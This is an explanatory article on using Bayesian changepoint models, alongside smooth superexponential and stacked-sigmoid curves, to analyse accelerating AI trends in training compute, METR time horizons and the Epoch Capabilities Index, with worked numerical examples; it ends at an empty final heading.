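# Sudden Breaks or Smooth Acceleration: Bayesian Changepoint Models of AI Trends

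## Two explanations of a trend that speeds up

Several measures of AI progress have grown faster in recent years than they did before. One explanation is that progress ran at a steady pace for years at a time, with sudden changes of pace in between. A Bayesian changepoint model is a precise statistical version of this explanation. In such a model, a quantity follows one steady trend and then switches to another at an unknown date. The analyst estimates the date and the trends on either side of it, and states the results as probabilities. The rival explanation is that growth has been speeding up all along, so the data follow a single curve that steepens continuously.

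### Steady growth on a logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time is fixed. If it starts at A and doubles every d months, its value after t months is A × 2^(t/d). The base-2 logarithm of that value is log₂A + t/d, which plots against t as a straight line with slope 1/d.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. Exponential growth, which curves upward on an ordinary chart, becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

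A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. A doubling time of 7 months means growth of about 3.3x a year, and one of 3.5 months means about 11x. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so changes of slope that look modest matter a lot. Over three years, the slower pace multiplies a quantity by about 35 and the faster one by about 1,250.

### Breaks and bends

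Suppose the latest points on such a chart sit above the line that fitted the earlier ones. One way to draw the trend is to put a straight segment through the old points and a steeper one through the new. The date when the trend switches is a changepoint, or break, and each stretch of steady exponential growth between breaks is a regime. A trend made of such segments is piecewise-exponential.

The other way is to draw one line that bends upward throughout. This is a smooth superexponential curve, whose growth rate rises continuously, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Unlike the first picture, this one has no break date to explain.

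Breaks come in two forms. At a kink, the growth rate changes but the level does not, so the two segments meet. At a jump, the level shifts suddenly, and the growth rate may change too. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year until a break at the end of year 2. In the kink below, the doubling time then falls to six months. In the plain jump, the quantity triples immediately and then keeps doubling every year.

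| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2, before the break | Year 2, after the break | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Kink | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Jump, same growth rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Jump, faster growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 192 |

The plain jump puts the quantity about 19 months ahead of its old schedule permanently, while the lead from the kink starts at zero and keeps growing. But a year after the break the jump still looks bigger (24 against 16), and an analyst with a few noisy measurements could easily mistake one for the other.

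### Three measures of progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that developers use to train a model. It measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Because it is a count, "ten times as much" has a literal meaning. Growth in training compute sped up around 2010 and has at times been very fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Amodei and Hernandez, who found a doubling time of about 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

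The time horizon measures AI models' abilities in units of human working time. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it in the same paper by Kwa and colleagues. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-processor code, takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

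Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted to the model's record. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so h is the model's time horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a horizon of 59 minutes, but the length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was only about 15 minutes. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so it also implies about 20% success on tasks of roughly four hours.

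A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

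Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, or grown about 3.3x a year, with hints of a faster pace from 2024. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so Kwa and colleagues found exponential growth without assuming it.

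The slope of the trend is also more certain than the individual points. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) carries the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times change by less than 10% in every variant, while the horizons themselves can change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The trend can steepen on the chart as it crosses the 2-to-30-minute range, even if models are not improving any faster.

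METR published one version of these measurements, TH1, in March 2025 and another, TH1.1, in January 2026. TH1.1 uses a larger set of 228 tasks, and METR warns that its readings above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

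The third measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), draws on a wider range of tests but gives up the natural unit. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale stitched together from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, works out how hard each benchmark is from the models that several benchmarks have in common. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* looks much like METR's:

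expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but from 25% to 72% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

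The ECI is measured in points rather than multiples because its formula uses capability and difficulty only through their difference, C − D. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Doubling all the differences and halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural unit either. Epoch AI sets both by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call a model at 150 "15% more capable" than one at 130, or to say that the ECI has doubled.

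Epoch AI writes that, in theory, a rise in score from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equal spacing depends on assuming that one S-shaped formula fits every benchmark, because the scale isn't tied to an outside measure such as the time a task takes humans.

In METR's formula, log h plays the same role as C in Epoch AI's, so the ECI behaves like a logarithm. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Analysts therefore plot training compute and time horizons on logarithmic scales and the ECI on a linear one. A straight line on the ECI chart, meaning a constant number of points gained per year, corresponds to steady exponential growth on the other two charts.

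### Which models count

Developers release many models that are meant to be small or cheap, and their scores are weak evidence of how fast the best AI is improving. Most trend studies therefore keep only frontier models, those at or near the best performance available when they came out. By default, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this rule strictly, including a model only if it scored higher than every earlier release. GPT-5 qualifies because it set a record of 150 on the ECI in August 2025. Grok 4 had come out a month earlier with a score of 146.9, but the study excludes it because the slightly older o3-pro had already scored 147.5.

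The rule discards most of the data. In an analysis of scores from September 2026, Epoch AI kept separate records for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all others. Out of well over 150 models, this left 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setters among the rest. The starting point was also a judgement. Epoch AI began with GPT-4, from March 2023, which it considered the first true frontier model in its data.

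Release habits can also distort a record-based trend. If companies start to release small improvements more often, records become more frequent and progress can look faster than it was. To guard against this, Epoch AI also ran its tests on daily values, linearly interpolated between records.

### The same past, different futures

With so few points, it can be hard to tell a break from a bend, and forecasts depend on which it is. If the kinked series in the table above is a time horizon in minutes, it runs 1, 2, 4, 16 and 64 over four years. The best-fitting quadratic on the logarithmic scale, a smooth curve, gives 1.0, 1.8, 4.5, 14.8 and 65.3, all within about 13% of the series. Real measurements are far too imprecise to reveal such a gap. For Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from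 5.3 to 66 hours.

If the broken line keeps its new slope, it reaches a horizon of one working month, which Kwa and colleagues put at 167 hours, about 3.6 years after the last measurement. The smooth curve reaches it in 2.5 years. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the times are 5.4 and 3.5 years, so the gap between the two forecasts grows from about one year to about two.

These numbers are invented, but real data can be just as ambiguous. In Epoch AI's 2026 report on acceleration, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of four measures, but several smooth curves did nearly as well on any single measure. In January 2026, Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, was unsure whether a recent, faster pace had replaced the long-run one, so she raised her median forecast for the end of the year from a little under 20 hours to 24. Within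 weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics provides a way to compare explanations when more than one fits the data. The analyst first assigns each explanation a prior, which is its probability before looking at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given explanation were true. The analyst multiplies each explanation's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. This gives the posterior, the probability of each explanation after seeing the data.

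Before the reading at the end of year 3 in the kink example, an analyst sees a 20% chance that the doubling time fell to six months at year 2 and an 80% chance that nothing changed. The reading is about 16 minutes. Suppose measurement is noisy enough that such a reading would turn up 50% of the time if the pace had changed and 10% of the time if it had not. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a break and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for no change. The posterior probability of a break is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08), or about 56%. This becomes the prior when the next model comes out.

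## How a Bayesian changepoint model works

The calculation above assumed a date when the pace might have changed and the size of that change. With real data, the analyst knows neither, so a full changepoint model assigns probabilities to the possible dates and sizes.

### The formula

With a single break, the model is

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ) + j × [t ≥ τ] + noise

Here y is the base-2 logarithm of the measured quantity and t is time in years. The intercept a is the starting level, b is the initial slope in doublings a year, and τ (tau) is the break date. The term max(0, t − τ) stays at zero until the break and then rises by one a year, so the slope changes from b to b + c. The bracket [t ≥ τ] equals 0 before the break and 1 from then on, so j is the size of the jump in doublings. The noise is a random error, usually from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. Its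 standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of the errors.

Setting j to zero gives a kink. The kink in the earlier table has a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and τ = 2. The plain jump in that table has c = 0 and j = 1.58, because tripling is 1.58 doublings. For the ECI, y is the score itself and the slopes are in points per year.

Including j makes the break harder to date precisely. When c and j are both free, the trend is two unconnected lines, and any date between the last reading on the old line and the first reading on the new one fits equally well. Without j, the lines have to meet at a kink, and the point where they cross dates the break more precisely.

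The formula also treats the errors in different readings as independent. That is only partly true of time horizons, because METR tests its models on largely the same tasks. If the human times for those tasks are all overestimated, every horizon is too long. This error changes *a* but not the slopes, which helps explain why ErnestScribbler found the doubling time so much more certain than the horizons.

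### Choosing the priors

The simplest prior for the break date gives every candidate date the same probability. An analyst could instead favour dates around September 2024, when the first public reasoning models appeared. That is reasonable if the analyst has grounds for it apart from the chart, but choosing the prior after seeing where the chart bends counts the same evidence twice.

A normal prior centred on zero for the slope change c allows for slowdowns as well as accelerations. If the analyst permits only positive values, the model cannot find a slowdown even when there is one. A narrower prior makes large changes less probable. With a standard deviation of 1 doubling a year, changes of more than 2 doublings a year in either direction have only about a 5% prior probability.

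A very wide prior on the change of slope works against finding a break, even though it may look cautious. It puts most of its probability on enormous changes that would make the readings extremely unlikely, which lowers the average fit of the model with a break. Green (1995), in *Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo computation and Bayesian model determination*, describes the extreme case of an "improper" prior, which is spread over an infinite range. With such a prior on the level of each regime, all the posterior probability would go to the model with the fewest breaks.

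Many analyses fix the number of breaks at one. Others put a prior on the number of breaks or on the chance of a break at each point in time.

The noise σ also needs a prior, over positive values only. Ten or twenty readings determine σ poorly, so it helps to know how precise the measurements are. The confidence interval that Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans about 3.6 doublings. If the errors are roughly normal on the logarithmic scale, that one reading has a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings.

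### From candidate dates to a forecast

To find the posterior for the break date, the analyst lists the candidate dates, for example the first day of every month. For each one, the analyst works out the likelihood of the readings. When the noise is normal and σ is known, this is proportional to

exp(−S / 2σ²)

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the trend. Multiplying each likelihood by the date's prior and rescaling, as before, gives the posterior.

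Each possible break date also implies its own forecast. The analyst averages these forecasts, weighting each by the posterior probability of its date. *Product Partition Models for Change Point Problems* (Barry and Hartigan, 1992) describes the same procedure for any number of breaks, with a prediction for each way of dividing up the data and an average over all the divisions.

If the slopes are also unknown, the likelihood of each date is an average over possible slopes, weighted by their prior. This average has an exact formula when the noise and the priors are normal and σ is known. In more complicated models, analysts approximate it by random sampling.

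### A seven-point example

Suppose an analyst knows that a trend starts at zero and rises by 1 doubling a year until a kink, then by 2 doublings a year. The only unknown is the year of the kink, which is 2, 3 or 4 with equal prior probability. The table compares seven yearly readings with the trend each kink year implies.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Sum of squared errors |
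|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 8.8 | |
| Break at year 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4.35 |
| Break at year 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 0.35 |
| Break at year 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2.75 |

Year 3 clearly fits best, but the analyst's confidence in it should depend on the noise. If σ is 0.5 doublings, then 2σ² is 0.5, and the likelihoods are proportional to exp(−8.7), exp(−0.7) and exp(−5.5), or about 0.0002, 0.497 and 0.004. Dividing each by their total gives year 3 a probability of about 99%.

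If σ is 1, then 2σ² is 2 and the likelihoods are proportional to 0.11, 0.84 and 0.25. Year 3 is still the most likely date, but its probability is only about 70%. Year 4 gets 21% and year 2 gets 9%. A σ of 1 is close to the precision of the Claude Opus 4.6 reading, so a break date based on similar measurements could easily be a year off.

By year 8, the three dates imply levels of 14, 13 and 12 doublings. With σ at 1, the weighted average is 12.9. On an ordinary scale, the highest forecast is four times the lowest.

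The example is also easier than real cases, because analysts do not know the new slope in advance. With a flat prior on the slope after the break, the probability of year 3 falls from 99% to about 61%, even with the smaller noise of 0.5, and each of the other dates gets roughly 20%. The earlier and later dates fit much better once the slope can adjust. The best slope is 1.65 doublings a year (a doubling time of 7.3 months) for a break at year 2, 1.96 (6.1 months) for year 3 and 2.56 (4.7 months) for year 4.

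So an error in the break date causes an error in the estimate of the current pace. A later break leaves less time for the same rise, so the new trend is steeper. The latest break gave the lowest forecast for year 8 when the analyst knew the slopes, but with the slopes unknown it gives the highest, 14.2 doublings against 11.9 for the earliest break. The gap widens every year after that. An analyst who settles on year 3 and ignores the alternatives will be overconfident about both the doubling time and the forecast.

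Data can provide strong evidence that a break happened and still leave its date uncertain. A standard test case for changepoint methods is a record of 192 serious British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. Green describes an earlier analysis by Raftery and Akman, who assumed that the disaster rate changed at most once. They found the record more than ten trillion times as probable under a model with one change as under a model with none. The most probable date was 10 March 1890, but the 95% interval ran from May 1887 to August 1895. Parliament passed a coal mines regulation act in 1887. An analyst who used only the most probable date would put the change more than two years after the law, but the data are also compatible with a much shorter gap.

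### Why samplers struggle with break dates

When a model has many unknowns, analysts usually approximate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A program moves at random among possible combinations of values, visiting the more probable ones more often. The combinations it visits serve as a sample from the posterior. Stan, PyMC and NumPyro are widely used software for this.

Their main method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, usually in a self-tuning version called NUTS. It works like a ball rolling over a landscape in which more probable values lie lower. The program repeatedly calculates the gradient, which is the slope under the ball, to work out where the ball goes next. A break date that can only be year 2, 3 or 4 has no gradient, because it can't take values in between.

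The usual solution is to marginalise the date, or "sum it out". Stan's *Latent Discrete Parameters* demonstrates this on the coal-mining record, with one disaster rate before the break and another after it. For each pair of rates the sampler tries, the program calculates the likelihood at every possible break year, multiplies it by that year's prior, and adds up the results. The total changes smoothly as the rates change, so the sampler can follow its gradient. Because each likelihood is a product of many small numbers, the program stores logarithms and uses a special function to add the probabilities without rounding them to zero.

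The program keeps a separate term for each year, so it can still recover the break date. Averaging these terms over the whole sample and rescaling them gives the posterior for the date. This is more accurate than drawing dates at random, because it calculates a probability even for very improbable years that random draws might never land on. The drawback is that each extra break multiplies the computation. With 100 candidate dates, Stan's simple method goes through 10,000 combinations for two breaks and a million for three.

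NumPyro sums out such variables automatically where it can, according to its *Markov Chain Monte Carlo (MCMC)*. PyMC has offered an experimental tool for the same purpose, described in its *MarginalModel*. PyMC can also combine two sampling methods instead of summing. *Imputation and Convergence*, a tutorial on the coal-mining model, samples the two rates with NUTS and the break date with Metropolis, an older method that needs no gradient.

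When the model has a jump, letting the break date take any value, such as year 3.27, makes sampling harder. Moving the date between two readings does not change the fit, while moving it past a reading changes the fit suddenly, so the landscape consists of flat terraces separated by cliffs. Nishimura, Dunson and Lu (2017), in *Discontinuous Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for discrete parameters and discontinuous likelihoods*, explain why the standard sampler fails here. Smaller steps reduce its errors on smooth ground but not at a cliff, because the gradient on either side contains no information about the drop. Their version of the method calculates whether the ball has enough energy to get over each cliff, and makes it bounce back if not.

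The failures can be severe. In *Advice/Peer Review*, a thread on Stan's forum, a user fitted two lines with a jump between them. The 95% interval for the break date ran from about −0.5 to 100, and the whole run gave only about as much information about the date as three independent draws would. One respondent suggested replacing the jump with a steep S-shaped curve, which has a gradient everywhere.

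Kinks cause less trouble because the fit changes gradually as the date moves, but the gradient still changes abruptly whenever the date passes a reading. Stan's *Step-like functions* warns that such functions, including one exactly equivalent to max(0, t − τ), can seriously hinder sampling. Chains can also get stuck. In another forum thread, *Issues with poisson changepoint model*, a run occasionally stayed at the edge of the permitted dates, which amounts to having no break. Replacing the uniform prior on the date with a broad normal one solved the problem. For an AI trend with a few dozen readings and one break, summing over monthly dates takes little computation and avoids these difficulties.

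### An unknown number of breaks

Adding a break never makes the best fit to past data worse, so an analyst who doesn't know the number of breaks needs a way to limit it. Barry and Hartigan (1993) proposed one method, which gives each position in the data a small prior probability, p, of being a break. Erdman and Emerson (2007) implemented it in the software package *bcp*. The program puts an on-off switch at every position and passes through the data repeatedly, resetting each switch at random with a probability that depends on the data and the other switches' current states. The share of passes in which a switch is on estimates the posterior probability of a break there.

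Green's reversible-jump sampler changes the number of breaks as it runs. At each step it tries one of four changes:

- move an existing break
- alter the level of one regime
- add a break at a random date, splitting one regime into two
- remove a break, merging two regimes into one

The sampler then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on the fit, the prior, and how likely it is to propose the reverse change. The share of the run spent with two breaks, for instance, is the posterior probability that there were two. For the coal-mining record, Green used a prior with an average of about three breaks and a maximum of 30. He also chose a prior that spaces the breaks out, because otherwise the model could insert very short regimes between readings, where there are no data to count against them. AI trends with only a few frontier models a year have long gaps between readings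 where such regimes could fit.

In *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, Chib (1998) numbers the regimes in order and gives each reading a hidden regime number, which can only stay the same or go up by one from one reading to the next. The analyst fits a separate model for each candidate number of regimes and compares how well the models predicted the data. In *Exact and efficient Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint problems*, Fearnhead (2006) draws directly from the posterior without MCMC, even when the number of breaks is unknown. The computation time grows with the square of the number of readings.

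These methods are applied to a complete record, whereas *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) updates the probabilities as each reading arrives. It tracks the "run length", the time since the last break, and uses a break hazard, the assumed probability per unit of time that a new break occurs. In the simplest version the hazard is constant, so a break is equally likely however long the current regime has lasted. A hazard of 20% a year means an average of five years between breaks and a 49% chance of at least one in the next three years.

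Suppose an analyst is sure that the old regime held through the last reading, and the hazard is 10%, meaning a 10% chance that a new regime begins with the next reading. Say that reading has a likelihood of 0.05 under the old trend and 0.30 under a new regime. Weighting each likelihood by its prior probability gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the old trend and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030 for a break, so the probability of a break rises to 0.030 / (0.045 + 0.030) = 40%. The assumed hazard can matter as much as the reading. With a hazard of 2%, the same reading would raise the probability of a break to only about 11%.

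Adams and MacKay average their forecasts over all possible run lengths. Right after a likely break, the forecasts become less certain because there are few readings from the new regime. To forecast far ahead, the analyst also has to allow for future breaks, as *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2004) does.

Few of these methods can be applied to AI trends without modification. Barry and Hartigan, Fearnhead, and Adams and MacKay all assume that the parameters of one regime are independent of those of the next. This assumption works when the level can jump at a break. At a kink, the new line has to start where the old one ended, so the regimes are linked and the shortcuts that rely on independence no longer apply directly. Green's approach is general enough to handle kinks, though his own example uses flat steps.

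### Segmented regression

Segmented regression fits the same broken lines but keeps only the best-fitting break date. In the seven-point example, it would choose year 3 whether the noise was 0.5 or 1, because year 3 has the smallest squared error in both cases. Its forecast would follow the year 3 line alone. Analysts often choose the number of breaks using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Despite its name, the BIC does not produce a probability for each break date.

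Erdman and Emerson compared the two approaches on US real interest rates from 1961 to 1986. Bai and Perron's best-fit method put breaks in 1972, 1979, 1981 and late 1982. The Bayesian method gave similar results for the first three but indicated noticeably more uncertainty about the fourth, which a list of dates alone would not show. The best-fit dates also depend on the settings. When Bai and Perron analyzed the same rates themselves, they required at least 15 quarters between breaks and reported changes in 1966, 1972 and 1980.

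Erdman and Emerson also ran simulations with known true levels. Across 20 patterns, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the truth in most cases, and the gains were largest when regimes were short or the data contained outliers. The methods performed about equally well with two or three long regimes. These tests used flat levels, so they are only indirect evidence about trends whose slope changes.

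No one appears to have published a full Bayesian changepoint fit to AI trend data. Analyses that look for breaks use segmented regression or a similar method. Epoch AI fit the piecewise model in its 2026 study of acceleration with the software package "segmented" and used BIC to choose between a single straight line and a line with one break. Two forum posts on METR's time horizons, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* and *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, also fit separate lines on either side of a single best break.

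*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, puts a break in April 2024. The slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just short of the study's threshold of a doubling for detecting an acceleration. A Bayesian fit could have given the probability that the pace had at least doubled and a range of plausible dates for the break.

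The closest thing to such a fit is *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which reanalyzes METR's results in Stan. It is fully Bayesian, but all four of its trends are smooth. The author considered adding a trend with a break around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but left it out because the Stan programs took so long to run.

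## The smooth curves, and why short records cannot exclude them

To test a broken line against a smooth curve, an analyst has to choose a formula for the curve. The main candidates differ in how quickly the growth rate rises.

### Formulas for a rising growth rate

As before, y is the base-2 logarithm of the quantity and t is time in years, so the slope of y is the growth rate in doublings a year. The simplest candidate is log-quadratic growth:

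y = a + b × t + q × t²

Here the growth rate is b + 2qt, which rises by the same amount every year. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the quantity is finite at every date. A negative q describes a slowdown.

In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself doubles every s years:

y = a + k × 2^(t/s)

This curve eventually overtakes any log-quadratic one, though it also stays finite. A hyperbolic curve does not. It reaches infinity at a date T:

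y = a + p × log₂(T / (T − t))

Every time the remaining time before T halves, the quantity goes through another p doublings.

Forecasters often express the hyperbolic curve as a rule: each doubling takes a fixed fraction f less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a time D, the next takes D(1 − f), the one after that D(1 − f)², and so on. Call the total for endless doublings S. Multiplying S by (1 − f) gives the same series without its first term, so S(1 − f) = S − D, and therefore

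S = D / f

If the first doubling takes six months and f is 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. That time falls to two and a half years if f is 20% and rises to ten if f is 5%. The rule matches the formula above with T = D/f and p = −1/log₂(1 − f), which is about 6.6 when f is 10%.

Each smooth curve in the table below starts at 1.7 doublings a year (a doubling time of about 7 months) and reaches 3.4 at year 4. The kinked line jumps from 1.7 to 3.4 at year 2. The entries are total doublings since year 0.

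| | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink at year 2 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| Log-quadratic | 4.3 | 10.2 | 17.9 | 27.2 |
| Double-exponential | 4.1 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 29.4 |
| Hyperbolic | 3.9 | 9.4 | 18.9 | infinite |

At year 4, all four trends are within one doubling of each other. Even at year 6 they are within two.

METR compared some of these shapes using models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a hyperbolic curve. This is evidence against strongly curved hyperbolas, but it cannot exclude a small f, because the rule approaches ordinary exponential growth as f approaches zero.

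### Kokotajlo's argument for ever-shorter doublings

Training compute cannot become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve for compute must fail before the date when it reaches infinity. An infinite time horizon would at least make sense, because it would mean the AI could do tasks of any length.

When METR published its first results in March 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, first author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued that the trend would eventually have to become superexponential. Under steady exponential growth, an AI that can reliably do tasks that take professionals ten years would need four more doublings, and perhaps two more years, before it could do tasks that take 160 years. Kokotajlo finds this implausible. In his view, an AI that can do tasks only up to a certain length must lack some skill that matters mainly for longer ones. He expects the step from one hour to ten hours to be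 harder than the step from one year to ten years. As an example of a superexponential trend, he suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last.

One objection is that skills usually improve gradually, so an AI need not acquire one suddenly. Kokotajlo agreed that gradual improvement is normal but thought it only complicated his argument.

Whether a horizon can become infinite also depends on how it is defined. If a ten-year horizon means doing everything that people can do in ten years, at least as well as they do it, then an AI that outperforms people at everything has an infinite horizon by definition. But METR's horizon depends on whether the AI succeeds at tasks, regardless of what people can do. Kokotajlo accepted that a horizon defined by success alone could keep growing smoothly without becoming infinite.

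Task length can also understate the difficulty of very long tasks, because METR bases it on how long the task took the people who completed it. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians who gave it seven years would have failed. Calling it a seven-year task understates how hard it is, so doublings at that length could be harder to achieve than they sound. After this discussion, Kokotajlo put less weight on the definition and more on the claim about skills.

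METR's researchers accept part of the argument. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the original time-horizon paper, notes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could technically have an infinite horizon. In a post on the limits of its method, METR calls this a good argument that horizons will eventually grow superexponentially, but adds that there is "little data" on how superexponential the growth will be. In the timelines model from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, the single parameter for how superexponential the growth is can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

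The argument also implies only that growth speeds up eventually, not when or how. It is compatible with no acceleration so far, and a sudden break shortly before AGI would fit it as well as a gradual curve. It is a reason to give hyperbolic growth some prior probability, but it doesn't help much in choosing f.

### Stacked S-curves

Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down. A single technology often follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If a new technology takes off as an older one flattens, the overall trend keeps rising in waves. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applied this idea to METR's data.

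They first fitted a single sigmoid:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × t + δ₂)

Here σ is the logistic function from METR's formula and γ is the ceiling. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, after which it gains fewer minutes each month. Ge and colleagues estimated that the inflection came on 6 June 2025, using 15 record-setting models ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR (2026) lists TH1 horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. If the curve was at about 100 minutes in June, its ceiling was only about 200 minutes.

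METR had also considered a sigmoid and, according to Ge and colleagues, placed its inflection point far in the future. Such disagreements are common when the data cover only the early part of the curve. That part looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, as METR points out.

Ge and colleagues also minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. Predicting 20 seconds for GPT-2, ten times its actual horizon, adds 0.09 to the total, while a 10% error for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, adds about 300. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

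Later models soon passed the ceiling, and the plateau that the single sigmoid implied did not happen. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had a TH1 horizon of 289 minutes, though its wide confidence interval included 200. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. That measurement used TH1.1, which gives somewhat longer horizons for recent models; GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the versions. But raising the ceiling by 55% only brings it to a little over five hours, roughly the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that METR's updated plot still showed some capabilities improving exponentially.

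Ge and colleagues' main model has two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection dates were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This version is harder to refute because its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. But a 12-hour horizon in February was well above both curves.

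The model's structure is useful even if the fitted dates are wrong. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially until the first inflection, slows as each technology levels off, and stops growing after the last. On a logarithmic scale, the technologies' growth rates add up, so three similar technologies would give slopes in the ratio 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. A plain product of sigmoids can therefore only slow down on that scale.

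The "1 +" in the two-part model allows the trend to accelerate. While reasoning is weak, the bracket stays close to 1 and adds almost nothing to growth. Once γ₂ × reasoning is well above 1, the bracket grows about as fast as reasoning, until reasoning levels off. The trend therefore steepens and later flattens. If each change happens quickly compared with the gaps between models, the curve is nearly an upward kink followed by a downward one.

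This makes stacked S-curves an intermediate case between breaks and a single smooth curve. They also lead to a different forecast, since fast growth lasts only as long as new technologies keep arriving. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether another technology as important as reasoning is coming. They present their model as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also consider plausible.

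### How alike a kink and a quadratic look

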